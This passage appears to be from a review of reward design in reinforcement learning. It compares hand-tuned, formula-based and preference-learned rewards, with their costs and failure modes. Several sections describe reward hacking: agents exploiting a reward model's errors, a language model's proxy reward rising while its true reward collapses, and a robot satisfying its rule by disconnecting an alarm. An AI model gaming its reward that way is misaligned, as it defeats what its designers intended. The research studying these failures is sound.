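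Two of the baselines may also have been weaker than they needed to be. The appendix gives different values for the reward machine: 5 for a subgoal, −1 for one out of order, −0.1 per step and 10 at the end. A subgoal there offsets the penalty for 50 steps, compared with 10 in the other version. With either set of values, the agent learned by plain Q-learning, without the counterfactual experiences that Toro Icarte and colleagues had used to make learning with reward machines far faster.

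The potential in the logic-guided baseline has a more serious problem. According to the text, automaton states closer to acceptance get a higher potential, but the printed formula gives them a lower one because it sets the potential to the number of transitions still needed. With γ = 0.9, moving from three remaining transitions to two then earns 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2, while staying at three earns 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3. The optimal policies are unaffected, but an agent whose estimates start at 0 would at first learn to avoid progress. The baseline would not have this problem if the program followed the text rather than the formula.

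The results are also hard to judge because they are mostly curves of reward and steps. The paper does not give the number of training runs, the number of ranked pairs, the weights in the score or the computing time, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance or how much ranking and computing the learned reward required.

It also does not specify which reward the curves measure. If they measure the hand-written reward, then, ignoring discounting, no agent could outscore one that had fully learned to maximize that reward. If the agent trained on the hand-written reward scored lower, it would still be learning, and the experiment would show that the learned reward speeds up training, but not that it describes the task better.

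### The validation and the theorem

Alinejad and colleagues also describe a second way to score trajectories. They first train a "teacher" agent in a simpler environment with the same automaton, and average its action values for each automaton transition. A trajectory's score is the sum of these averages over its steps. In larger grids, of up to 20 × 20 cells, agents learned faster with the teacher's values than without them. But the teacher needs its own reward, so someone still has to choose numbers for the simpler environment.

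They validated this second kind of score in Dungeon Quest. Over 200 trajectories, the score had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward received and a rank correlation of 0.92 with the number of subgoals completed. They then took 200 partial trajectories and let a trained policy continue 50 times from the end of each. The policy completed the task 94 per cent of the time after trajectories with above-median scores and 73 per cent after the others.

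The score clearly tracks progress in that environment, which is not very surprising because a trajectory that has completed more subgoals has fewer left to complete. The test evaluates only the score, not the accuracy of the reward model fitted to the rankings, and it covers one of the six environments.

According to the paper's theorem, the learned policy is close to optimal for the true objective. Its main assumption is that the learned return is within a small error of the true return on most trajectories. Rankings cannot guarantee this, because they do not determine the reward's scale. The proof also applies the assumption to the final policy's trajectories, although the assumption covers only trajectories like those in the training data. In the static variant, which learns from random behaviour, the final policy's trajectories may have little in common with the training data.

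### Rewards learned from people

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues made a broader comparison on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure the result. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 judgements came close to agents trained on the true reward. Depending on the task, human judgements ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient.

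Agents trained on 1,400 synthetic judgements did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the fitted reward was better shaped, because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a reward. On a four-legged robot, training with human judgements worked better than training with synthetic ones, apparently because the human judges had been told to prefer a robot that stood upright.

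The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human judgements per game, were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent outperformed one trained on the true score with a similar algorithm. In Qbert, the agent trained on human judgements never got past the first level. For each task, the human results come from a single run.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares hand-tuned and learned rewards in Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a craft between two flags. The reward is a weighted sum of eight features. Eleven practitioners, all with advanced degrees, tried to find good weights. They watched 15 pairs of clips for which an expert had chosen the better landing, and after every adjustment they saw the return their weights gave each clip.

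Six of the eleven also saw an alignment coefficient. When there are no ties, this is the share of pairs that the weights rank in the same order as the expert did, minus the share they rank in the opposite order. Agreement on 12 of 15 pairs gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Agents trained on this group's final weights landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the group without the coefficient (p = 0.042).

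A program then fitted the same eight weights to all 148 of the expert's judgements. The success rate was 50 per cent with the usual Bradley-Terry loss and 70 per cent with Soft-TAC, a loss that is a smooth version of the alignment coefficient. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.29), but Soft-TAC did significantly better than the practitioners who tuned without the coefficient.

Under Soft-TAC, one mistaken judgement has only a limited effect on the weights, because once the model is badly wrong about a pair, a larger error adds almost nothing to the loss.

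All of these rewards did worse than the one supplied with Lunar Lander. The same was true of two simulated robot tasks, Reacher and Hopper, where a neural network learned the reward from thousands of pairs. Only in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7 did a learned reward win:

| Task | Measure | Supplied reward | Learned, Bradley-Terry | Learned, Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | landings on the pad | 100% | 50% | 70% |
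| Reacher | return | −3.5 | −30.6 | −23.3 |
| Hopper | return | 2,540 | 991 | 1,011 |
| Gran Turismo 7 | lap time in seconds | 276.0 | 277.7 | 270.7 |

The racing result gives only limited support for learning rewards. Soft-TAC learned one weight, the reward for progress along the track, and kept all the others fixed. It raised that weight from 1 to 7, but a designer who wanted faster laps could also have tried a larger value. The 1,429 comparisons used to learn the weight came from lap times rather than human judgments of the driving.

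The Hopper result is harder to explain, because Christiano and colleagues nearly matched the true reward on their version of the task with 700 judgements, while Muslimani and colleagues had about 5,700 pairs per person. One likely reason is that Muslimani and colleagues used a fixed set of ratings, while Christiano and colleagues collected judgements as the agent improved. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues also got poor results when they collected judgements only at the start of training.

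The way these studies measure success is also biased. On Reacher and Hopper, agents are scored by the supplied reward itself, so an agent that behaves as people prefer can still score lower. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robot movements with the true returns displayed above them. In some comparisons, most of the volunteers still chose the movement with the lower return because the other looked clumsy or indirect. Studies can compare a learned reward with a true one only on tasks that already have a true reward, where designers have the least need to learn one.

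Most preference research in robotics relies on synthetic judges because human answers cost too much, according to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026). *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review covering 2012 to 2024, in which fewer than half of the proposed algorithms were tested with people other than the authors.

### The price of a judgement

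Human raters in Christiano and colleagues' experiments took three to five seconds per comparison, and between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task. Training a backflip took 900 comparisons. For an Atari game, about 5,000 comparisons cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. Judgements that need a doctor or an engineer would cost far more.

How many judgements a program needs depends mainly on how much of the reward is unknown:

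| What the program has to learn | Human judgements |
|---|---|
| a neural network for an Atari game | 5,500 |
| a neural network for a simulated robot | 700 |
| weights for eight known features in Lunar Lander | 148 |
| priorities among four stated objectives for a robot that carries coffee | 10 |
| weights for known features in tabletop and navigation tasks | 6 |

The last two rows come from user studies in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) and *CRED* (2026). An answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit, so six answers can distinguish at most 64 candidate rewards. That may be enough to set rough weights on a few features, but it cannot determine a neural network from scratch. So few answers can be enough because someone has already decided which features matter and written code to measure them, which is part of the work of writing a reward by hand.

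People also make mistakes when they label preferences. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts used each of two labelling tools for 21 minutes. Measured against the true reward, 12.8 per cent of their judgements were wrong when they compared clips in pairs, and 10.8 per cent when they used an interactive display of groups of clips. Agents trained on judgements from the group display received more reward on average, but with so few participants the difference was not statistically significant.

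### Fewer questions and cheaper judges

A program can learn from fewer judgements by choosing which pairs of clips to ask about. Suppose it keeps two candidate reward models. For one pair, both models predict a 50 per cent chance that the judge prefers the first clip. For another pair, one model predicts 90 per cent and the other 10. The average prediction is 50 per cent for both pairs, but only the judge's answer on the second pair will help to decide between the models. The expected information gain is about 0.53 bits for the second pair and zero for the first.

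Using this idea with a neural network requires many plausible versions of the network, and training each one separately is slow. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) let the network's parameters vary in only 200 directions. Their program tracks a probability distribution over these directions and updates it using only the latest answer. It ran about five times as fast as a set of five separately trained networks.

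Zhou and Biyik allowed 60 questions per task on 12 tasks with synthetic judges. Agents trained on the resulting rewards did as well as agents trained on the true reward, or slightly worse. Of the three criteria they tried for choosing questions, only information gain did at least as well as random choice for all five methods in the comparison. But when a crowd of real people gave the answers, none of the methods predicted them well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to disagreement within the crowd, since their method assumes a single set of preferences.

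Another way to save human effort is to let a vision-language model answer the easy questions. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, use a small model that measures how well an image matches a text such as "open the door". It is fast but often wrong, and agents trained on its scores alone failed. Their program therefore checks each of its answers against the current reward model:

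- If the reward model finds the answer plausible, the program keeps it.
- If the reward model gives the answer a probability below about one in a thousand, the program reverses it.
- In between, the program may send the question to a better judge, who can be a person or a large vision-language model.

The better judge's answers also improve the small model. On eight tasks with a simulated robot arm, the method needed 50 to 80 per cent fewer answers from the better judge than a standard method with similar results. After the small model had adapted to one task, a related task needed as few as 2,500 answers instead of 25,000. At three to five seconds per answer, a person would work for 2 to 3.5 hours instead of 21 to 35. But Ghosh and colleagues report no human participants, and real people make mistakes, so the reduction may be different with them.

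The large model took about 5 seconds per answer, so the 20,000 answers in one comparison would take about 28 hours if requested one at a time. The small model answers in less than a hundredth of a second. Combining the two halved the number of calls to the large model without making the agents perform worse.

### Writing a formula and an event detector

A reward from a formula needs no judgements, but someone has to write the formula and define when each event in it has occurred. RLAF requires similar setup, since it needs an automaton, a detector for every subgoal and a measure of distance before it can rank anything.

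A logically correct formula can still guide an agent poorly. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, give the example of a grid of nine rooms in which the target region includes a closed room where any agent that enters gets stuck. Their program, AutoSpec, finds such problems by looking at where trained agents succeed and fail, and then changes the specification. It can shrink a target region, enlarge a forbidden one, add a waypoint, exclude bad starting points or add another route. Removing the closed room from the target raised the success rate from 15 to 85 per cent.

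Every trajectory that satisfies the revised specification also satisfies the original, so AutoSpec cannot make the task easier by dropping a requirement. But the revised specification may exclude other valid ways to do the task.

In environments of 100 rooms with random walls, AutoSpec raised success from about 20 to about 60 per cent and increased computing time from 240 to 390 seconds. The increase in time was moderate because the program retrained only the parts of the task it had changed. But AutoSpec can repair only what the agent has explored. With a learning algorithm that spread its effort over all parts of the task at once, some stages never succeeded, so AutoSpec had no successful trajectories to base a repair on.

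The automaton can also grow quickly with the number of subgoals. A task with ten subgoals in a fixed order needs about 11 states. If the agent may complete them in any order, the automaton has to record which ones are finished, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. With 20 subgoals it takes about a million. Alinejad and colleagues acknowledge this growth, which also affects their learned reward because the automaton's state is one of its inputs.

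They also point out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of trajectories, so 200 trajectories give 19,900 pairs and 2,000 give about two million. This matters less because comparing two scores takes almost no time and the program can fit the reward to a sample of the pairs.

Neither paper measured how long people take to write the specifications, so we can't say whether an hour spent writing a formula achieves more than an hour spent comparing clips.

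### Tuning and retraining

At least one study has measured the work of tuning numerical rewards. Practitioners in the Lunar Lander study adjusted their weights almost as often with the alignment coefficient (44 times on average) as without it (50 times), but the coefficient led to better weights, and those who used it reported a workload about 30 per cent lower.

They also never had to train an agent while they worked, because returns and alignment can be computed from recorded clips. Designers usually test new weights by training an agent with them. Muslimani and colleagues trained five agents to evaluate each final reward, and doing so after all 44 adjustments would have taken 220 training runs. Potentials can reduce the need for such runs, since Jeon and colleagues found that a running robot's performance depended much less on the weights when each score served as a potential.

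Learned rewards replace tuning with repeated rounds of judging, fitting and training. Changing the task later is expensive in all three approaches, but what has to be redone differs:

| | Numerical reward written by hand | Reward from a formula | Reward from human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| People supply | features and weights | a formula and a detector for each event | comparisons, and sometimes features |
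| Measured effort | 44 to 50 adjustments for eight weights | writing time not measured | 6 to 148 judgements with known features, 700 to 5,500 for a neural network |
| Main way to save effort | alignment feedback on recorded clips | automatic refinement, for 150 seconds of extra computing | vision-language models, with 50 to 80% fewer answers from the better judge |
| Grows fastest with | the number of weights to balance | the number of subgoals that can come in any order | the complexity of the reward model |
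| After a change of task | choose new weights and retrain | edit the formula and retrain the affected parts | collect new judgements, fewer if the tasks are related |

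## How each kind of reward fails

Every kind of reward can be wrong, but they differ in what usually goes wrong, whether anyone is likely to notice, and what limits the damage. Mistakes in hand-written numerical rewards are the best documented, because researchers have watched people write them.

### Rewards tuned by trial and error

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to write a reward for a small game. The agent moves on a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst states. A reward of 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise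 matches the task exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it.

Even so, 97 per cent of the participants added rewards for other things, and 53 per cent submitted a reward whose optimal policy failed the task for some positions of the food and water. Many of these rewards worked when the food and water were close together but failed when they were far apart.

The main cause was that 83 per cent of the participants ranked the four situations by how good they seemed and picked numbers to match. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant chose 1 for neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1 for both. With these rewards, the optimal policy is to stay at the water and drink, even though the order looks sensible. If the food is nine steps away, a round trip brings about ten steps of eating at 1 each, nine steps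 back at −1 and nine steps out at 0.3, even if the agent never gets thirsty on the way out. Ignoring discounting, that totals 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. Drinking forever earns at least about 0.18 per step.

The participants also fitted their rewards to one algorithm. Of 22 who tried several rewards and settled on one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had rejected another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues then trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking (rank correlation 0.07). One reward led to 232,055 steps without hunger over all of training with one algorithm and 107 with another. These results come from one simple game, but such mistakes are unlikely to be rarer in harder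 tasks.

Published rewards have similar faults. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. In 13 of them, the reward used bonuses or penalties to encourage habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined in detail, eight used such shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the task reward or discussed policy invariance.

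They then used simple arithmetic to compare the returns for two cases. In the first, a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the second, it stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards they could test gave a higher return for crashing than for staying parked.

A similar calculation shows how much risk a reward accepts. If a successful trip earns 10, a crash −90 and staying parked 0, driving has a higher expected return than staying parked whenever more than 90 per cent of trips succeed. The reward therefore accepts one crash for every nine successful trips. All nine published rewards accepted crashes more often than Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. The strictest accepted about 2,000 times as many. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

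With a realistic crash penalty, a car that still drives badly might learn never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value during training. The smaller penalty is temporary shaping, and the task reward stays the same throughout.

All eight research teams that described how they designed their rewards had used trial and error. Trial and error usually catches blatant loopholes, because someone sees the agent driving in circles, for example, and changes the reward. A crash penalty that is too small is harder to spot, since a car that crashes may not have learned to drive yet. Designers can also compare a reward's ranking of trajectories with people's rankings, as the practitioners in the Lunar Lander study did. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for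 this comparison and warns that the metric can mislead designers if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they want.

### Rewards written by language models

A language model can write the reward as a short program. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on nine grid worlds and four simulated robots. In one condition the model wrote the reward once. In another, an agent trained on the reward for 500 episodes, a program checked the results for signs of trouble, and the model revised the reward, up to three times. These are the success rates at the end of training for four of the grid worlds, averaged over ten runs:

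| Task | No added reward | Written once | Written and revised | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The reward programs the model wrote had two main faults. Some misused the interface, for example by assigning the wrong numbers to actions, and some gave a reward at every step. One program gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task about 5 per cent of the time. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.02 at every step for ever has a discounted total of 2, so it can outweigh a single reward of 1 at the goal.

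The table makes the revisions look more useful than they probably were, because the revising model also received a written list of common mistakes. When the researchers supplied this list and the training results but no diagnosis, success was 87.6 per cent on DoorKey and 70.7 per cent on KeyCorridor, neither significantly different from full revision. They then gave three language models the list and a complete description of the interface from the start, and revision made no significant difference in any of six comparisons. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, reached 91 and 84 per cent on the two tasks with its first attempts. Much of the unreliability therefore seems to come from weak models and incomplete instructions.

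The automatic check could also make a reward worse. It reported a fault whenever reward was high and success was low. The running robots had no test for success, so the program recorded a success rate of 0 and reported a fault every time. In response, the language model removed useful parts of its reward. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the agent ended with a return of 525, compared with 882 for an agent given the same amount of training with the standard reward. In the grid worlds, a bad reward is easy to notice because a program can check whether the agent reached the goal. Without such a test, someone has to read the code or watch the agent to notice a bad reward.

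### Formulas that state the wrong task

For tasks that end, a program can translate a temporal-logic formula into a reward exactly. For tasks that never end, the difficulties of translation are well understood. But even an exact translation will train the agent on the wrong task if the formula doesn't describe the intended one.

Suppose a designer wants the agent to stay out of the factory before it has wood, and writes "not factory until wood". By the definition of "until", wood must eventually come, so an agent that never goes near either place violates the formula. Someone else might write "eventually (wood and factory)" for a task with two stops. This asks the agent to be in both cells at the same step, which is impossible. A third designer wants a robot to leave when an alarm sounds, and writes

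always (if alarm, then eventually exit)

A robot that disconnects the alarm satisfies this without ever leaving.

When a formula requires too much or something impossible, the mistake is usually easy to notice, because the agent fails or does something plainly unnecessary. Formulas that require too little are more dangerous, because the mistake may not show in the training results. The robot that disconnects the alarm, for example, has a success rate of 100 per cent.

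A designer can look for such mistakes before training by listing short traces that the automaton accepts. In the task of getting wood, then reaching the factory and never touching lava, each step is labelled wood, factory, lava or nothing, which gives 256 possible traces of four steps. The correct formula accepts 33 of them. The looser version, "eventually wood and eventually factory, and always not lava", accepts 50. In each of the 17 extra traces, the agent visits the factory only before it gets wood, so the designer will probably spot the error. With ten propositions that can be true in any combination, there are about a trillion traces of four steps, so the designer can check only a sample.

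Automatic repair does not solve this problem. AutoSpec, Ambadkar and colleagues' program for refining formulas that guide an agent poorly, never drops a requirement, so it cannot remove one that the designer included by mistake. It could in principle tighten a formula that is too loose, but it attempts a repair only when the agent's probability of completing some stage of the task is below a chosen threshold. The robot that disconnects the alarm already satisfies its formula, so AutoSpec would not attempt a repair.

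Someone who knows the notation can read a formula and argue about it, which is much harder to do with a neural network fitted to people's judgements.

### Why a small error in a reward model can cause a large loss

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons that they left out of its training. A good result does not guarantee that an agent trained on the model will behave well, for the following reasons:

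1. The test result is an average over the comparisons people made, so a mistake about a rare behaviour hardly affects it.
2. The agent searches for whatever behaviour scores highest, however rare that behaviour was in the comparisons.
3. If the model greatly overrates a rare behaviour, the agent may adopt it and repeat it all the time.
4. The agent then loses the full difference between the best behaviour and this one, and the rarity of the behaviour in the data does nothing to reduce the loss.

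Suppose a robot can fold a shirt neatly, fold it loosely or push it off the table, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The reward model scores both folds correctly but gives pushing the shirt off a 3, perhaps because an empty table looks tidy. One in 1,000 of the comparisons is between pushing and a neat fold, and the rest are between a neat fold and a loose one. If judges follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a perfect model has an average loss of 0.5820 and this model has 0.5828. No ordinary test would detect the difference, but an agent that always picks the highest score would push every shirt off the table and earn a true reward of 0 instead of 2.

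Language-model developers normally limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives the ideal result of this limit: each behaviour's original probability is multiplied by exp(β × score) and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A larger β means stronger optimisation. Suppose the robot starts by pushing one shirt in 1,000 off the table and folds the others neatly or loosely with equal probability:

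| β | Shirts pushed off | Average score from the model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.74 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 1.99 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 22.8% | 2.22 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 97.8% | 2.98 | 0.04 |

Mild optimisation helps because the reward model scores folding correctly. Stronger optimisation leads the policy to exploit the model's error, and the true reward collapses while the model's score keeps rising. By 2022, researchers had observed the same rise and fall of true reward in language models.

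Anyone who watches only the proxy reward sees steady progress. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of a language model for legal reasoning, the proxy reward used in training averaged 1.02 over the second half of the run, while the true reward averaged 0.03. Responses had grown by 87 words on average, and many reached the length limit.

The problem can arise without any training of the agent, when a developer samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that, judged by the same reward model, the chosen response beats a single random one with probability n/(n + 1), which is 99 per cent for n = 99. But the loss in true reward can grow roughly as the square root of n, so quadrupling the number of samples can double the loss.

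*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves a result of this kind for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. As the number of comparisons grows, the error in the fitted weights shrinks, when measured in the directions that the comparisons cover. But the paper also gives cases in which an agent that picks the highest-scoring action loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are.

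Their remedy is to make the agent pessimistic, so that it ranks actions by a cautious estimate, the score minus an allowance for uncertainty. In the shirt example, the data include many folds, so the allowance might be only 0.1 for each kind of fold but 2 for pushing the shirt off. The cautious estimates are then 1.9 and 0.9 for the folds and 1 for pushing the shirt off, so the agent folds neatly. Under suitable assumptions about the data, Zhu and colleagues showed that a pessimistic agent's loss shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.

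Pessimism works because the data only have to cover good behaviour, not every behaviour the agent might try. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) measures coverage with a coefficient equal to one divided by a behaviour's probability in the data. A neat fold that makes up half of the data has a coefficient of 2, while a push that makes up 1/2,000 of it has a coefficient of 2,000. The guarantee for an agent that picks the highest score depends on the largest coefficient among the policies it might choose, whereas the guarantee for a pessimistic agent depends only on the optimal policy's coefficient.

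The weak point is the allowance for uncertainty, which is hard to calculate for a neural network. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) approximates it by measuring how far a response's internal features are from those of the model's responses before reinforcement learning. This catches responses with unusual features, but it would miss a bad response that the network represents in the same way as a good one.

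Developers can also collect new judgements on the behaviour that the agent has drifted towards, as Christiano and colleagues did throughout training. *How to post-train on a surrogate* examines which responses to check when reliable labels are limited and all checking must happen before optimisation. Its method selects responses by a worst-case analysis over a set of possible rewards, rather than by how uncertain the reward model is.

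### Features that only happen to go with success

Mistakes like the one in the shirt example often come from a feature that accompanied good behaviour in the training data without causing it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right and agents can learn to run right instead of collecting the coin. A reward model trained only on such levels would have the same difficulty, because running right and collecting the coin would each explain every comparison.

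Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that irrelevant features, mistaken judgements and missing information about the state could each make reward misidentification worse. Agents trained on the resulting rewards moved into situations unlike those in the comparisons, where they earned high learned rewards but low true rewards.

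A reward model that works for one agent may still fail for another. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* used learned rewards to train new agents from scratch and found that the rewards could fail, both in small tabular tasks and in continuous control. A likely reason is that people had corrected the reward model's mistakes only where the first agent ran into them, and a new agent explores differently. Training a new agent is therefore a useful test, although it requires a second training run.

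### Fixed rules with learned preferences

Formulas and preferences fail in different ways, so some researchers combine them. These researchers write the rules that must always hold as a formula, and use preferences only to learn how to choose among behaviours that follow the rules.

Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with weighted signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities. It computes a robustness degree as usual, except that each part of the formula has a positive weight. "φ and ψ", for instance, has the value

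min(w₁ × robustness of φ, w₂ × robustness of ψ)

Suppose the rule is to keep a minimum distance from pedestrians and stay below a speed limit. Drive A has margins of 3 for distance and 1 for speed, and drive B has 1 and 3. With weights of 0.3 on distance and 1 on speed, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.3, which suits a passenger who cares more about distance. Swapping the weights swaps the scores, which suits a passenger who cares more about driving slowly. Drive C comes too close to a pedestrian, so its distance margin is −0.5. Positive weights cannot change the sign of a margin, so C scores below A and B whatever the passenger prefers.

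The program looks for weights under which each drive that a person preferred scores higher than the one they rejected. In a pilot study, eight people compared simulated drives at a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. The method captured their preferences about as well as existing preference-learning methods, but those usually led to unsafe choices and the weighted formula did not. Eight people are too few to measure how well the method captures preferences, but the safety result follows from the mathematics rather than from the sample.

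The drawback is that some preferences may be impossible to express. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, give an example with the formula "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0" and four trajectories whose margins are (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8). Weights can produce only 7 of the 24 possible rankings. No choice of weights fits someone who prefers both extreme trajectories to both moderate ones, because ranking the first above the second requires w₂ to be more than 16 times w₁, and ranking the fourth above the third requires w₁ to be more than 16 times w₂.

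Writing the same formula twice, joined by "or", keeps its meaning but adds weights, which makes all 24 rankings possible. Joining the two copies with "and" does not help. A designer may therefore have to choose between equivalent formulas based on which preferences each can represent. The protection also covers only what the rules mention. If the formula mentions pedestrians but not cyclists, no choice of weights will protect cyclists.

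Preferences can also repair a hand-written reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the optimal policy for the repaired reward is at least as good as a chosen reference policy. An ordinary reward model has no such guarantee. However, the proof assumes that people compare whole trajectories by regret and never make a mistake, and in the delivery game even the regret model predicted people's choices only modestly better than guessing.

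In *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rahmani and Fu (2025) learn the goals as well as their order. In their example, a robot bee pollinates a garden. Its owner most prefers that it pollinate the tulips first and then at least one other kind of flower. The worst outcome is that it pollinates nothing, only daisies or only orchids. Two outcomes fall in between, and the owner cannot compare them: tulips alone, and two kinds of flower starting with daisies or orchids. A numerical reward would have to rank one above the other or give them equal value. Rahmani and Fu instead learn an automaton whose states have ranks, some of which can be incomparable.

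Their algorithm recovers the smallest correct automaton exactly if the comparisons include enough informative examples. Without that condition, deciding whether any automaton with at most k states fits a given set of comparisons is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The algorithm also assumes that every answer is correct, whereas the Bradley-Terry model allows for mistakes. However, the designer can inspect the automaton's states and ranks before the robot acts on them.
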